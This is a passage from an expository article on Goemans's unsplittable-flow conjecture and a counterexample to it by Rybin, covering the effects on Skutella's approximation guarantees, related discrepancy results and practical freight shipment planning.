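A result for a larger class of vectors, those of ordinary length at most 1, gives some reason for caution about the fixed constant. *An elementary proof of the Komlós conjecture* (2026) reports that Kintali has disproved the fixed bound on running totals for this class. In Kintali's examples the totals must grow at least in proportion to √(log log n), which is extremely slow. Because the class is larger, this does not by itself settle the prefix Beck–Fiala problem, but it shows that a fixed bound can hold for the final total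 and fail for the running totals.

### Approximation algorithms

No proved guarantee depended on Goemans's conjecture, so none has to be withdrawn. What changes is which improvements remain possible.

When every arc can carry the largest shipment, Skutella's algorithm guarantees a congestion factor of 3 within a given budget. Goemans's conjecture would have lowered this to 2, the factor guaranteed without costs. An allowance of λD gives a factor of 1 + λ, so even if 9/8 D turned out to be enough on every network, this argument would give only 17/8.

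A factor of 2 may still be possible by another argument. Rybin's example relies on arcs whose fractional load is less than the largest shipment, such as v→w, which carries 9 units when D is 15. If every arc can carry 15 units and all capacities are then doubled, any two shipments fit together on u→v and v→w. The shipments for t1 and t2 can still conflict on s→u, because the shipment for t3 always crosses it too. But one conflict is not enough for a cost gap, so doubling the capacities always preserves cost on this network. The counterexample leaves open whether that holds in general.

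The counterexample does not affect work that uses the 1999 theorem without costs. For example, Debgupta and colleagues use a modified version of its algorithm for networks with several sources. If D is at most a third of the smallest capacity, they can route everything in six rounds. They put half the fractional flow in each of two copies of the network and round each copy, which serves most terminals in two rounds. The remaining terminals, which receive flow from both copies, are divided into four groups with one round each. In each of these four rounds, the load on an arc of capacity c is at most c/2 + 3D/2, which is no more than c because D is at most c/3.

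### Planning real shipments

For a freight company, the conjecture would have meant that keeping shipments whole never raises the cost of a plan, as long as each link can take one extra shipment of the largest size, D. The counterexample rules out that guarantee, but the possible loss on Rybin's network is at most 9.4% of the cost, and allowing each link another D/8 of capacity removes it. That extra capacity would hardly matter on a busy link. If the plan puts 100D on a link, the limit rises from 101D to 101.125D.

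These figures apply to one small network. For large networks with many shared links, no one has proved that even a hundred extra shipments per link are enough to avoid a rise in cost. A company can still compare its whole-shipment plan with the fractional one, whose cost is a lower bound for any plan that fits within the same capacities. For small networks, it can also compute the best whole-shipment plan directly, although the time needed may grow very quickly with the size of the network.

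Some companies can keep the original guarantee by choosing shipment sizes that divide one another. If every shipment is 1, 2, 4 or 8 pallets, for example, Skutella's theorem still gives a plan that keeps each shipment whole, costs no more than the plan that splits them, and overloads no link by more than 8 pallets.
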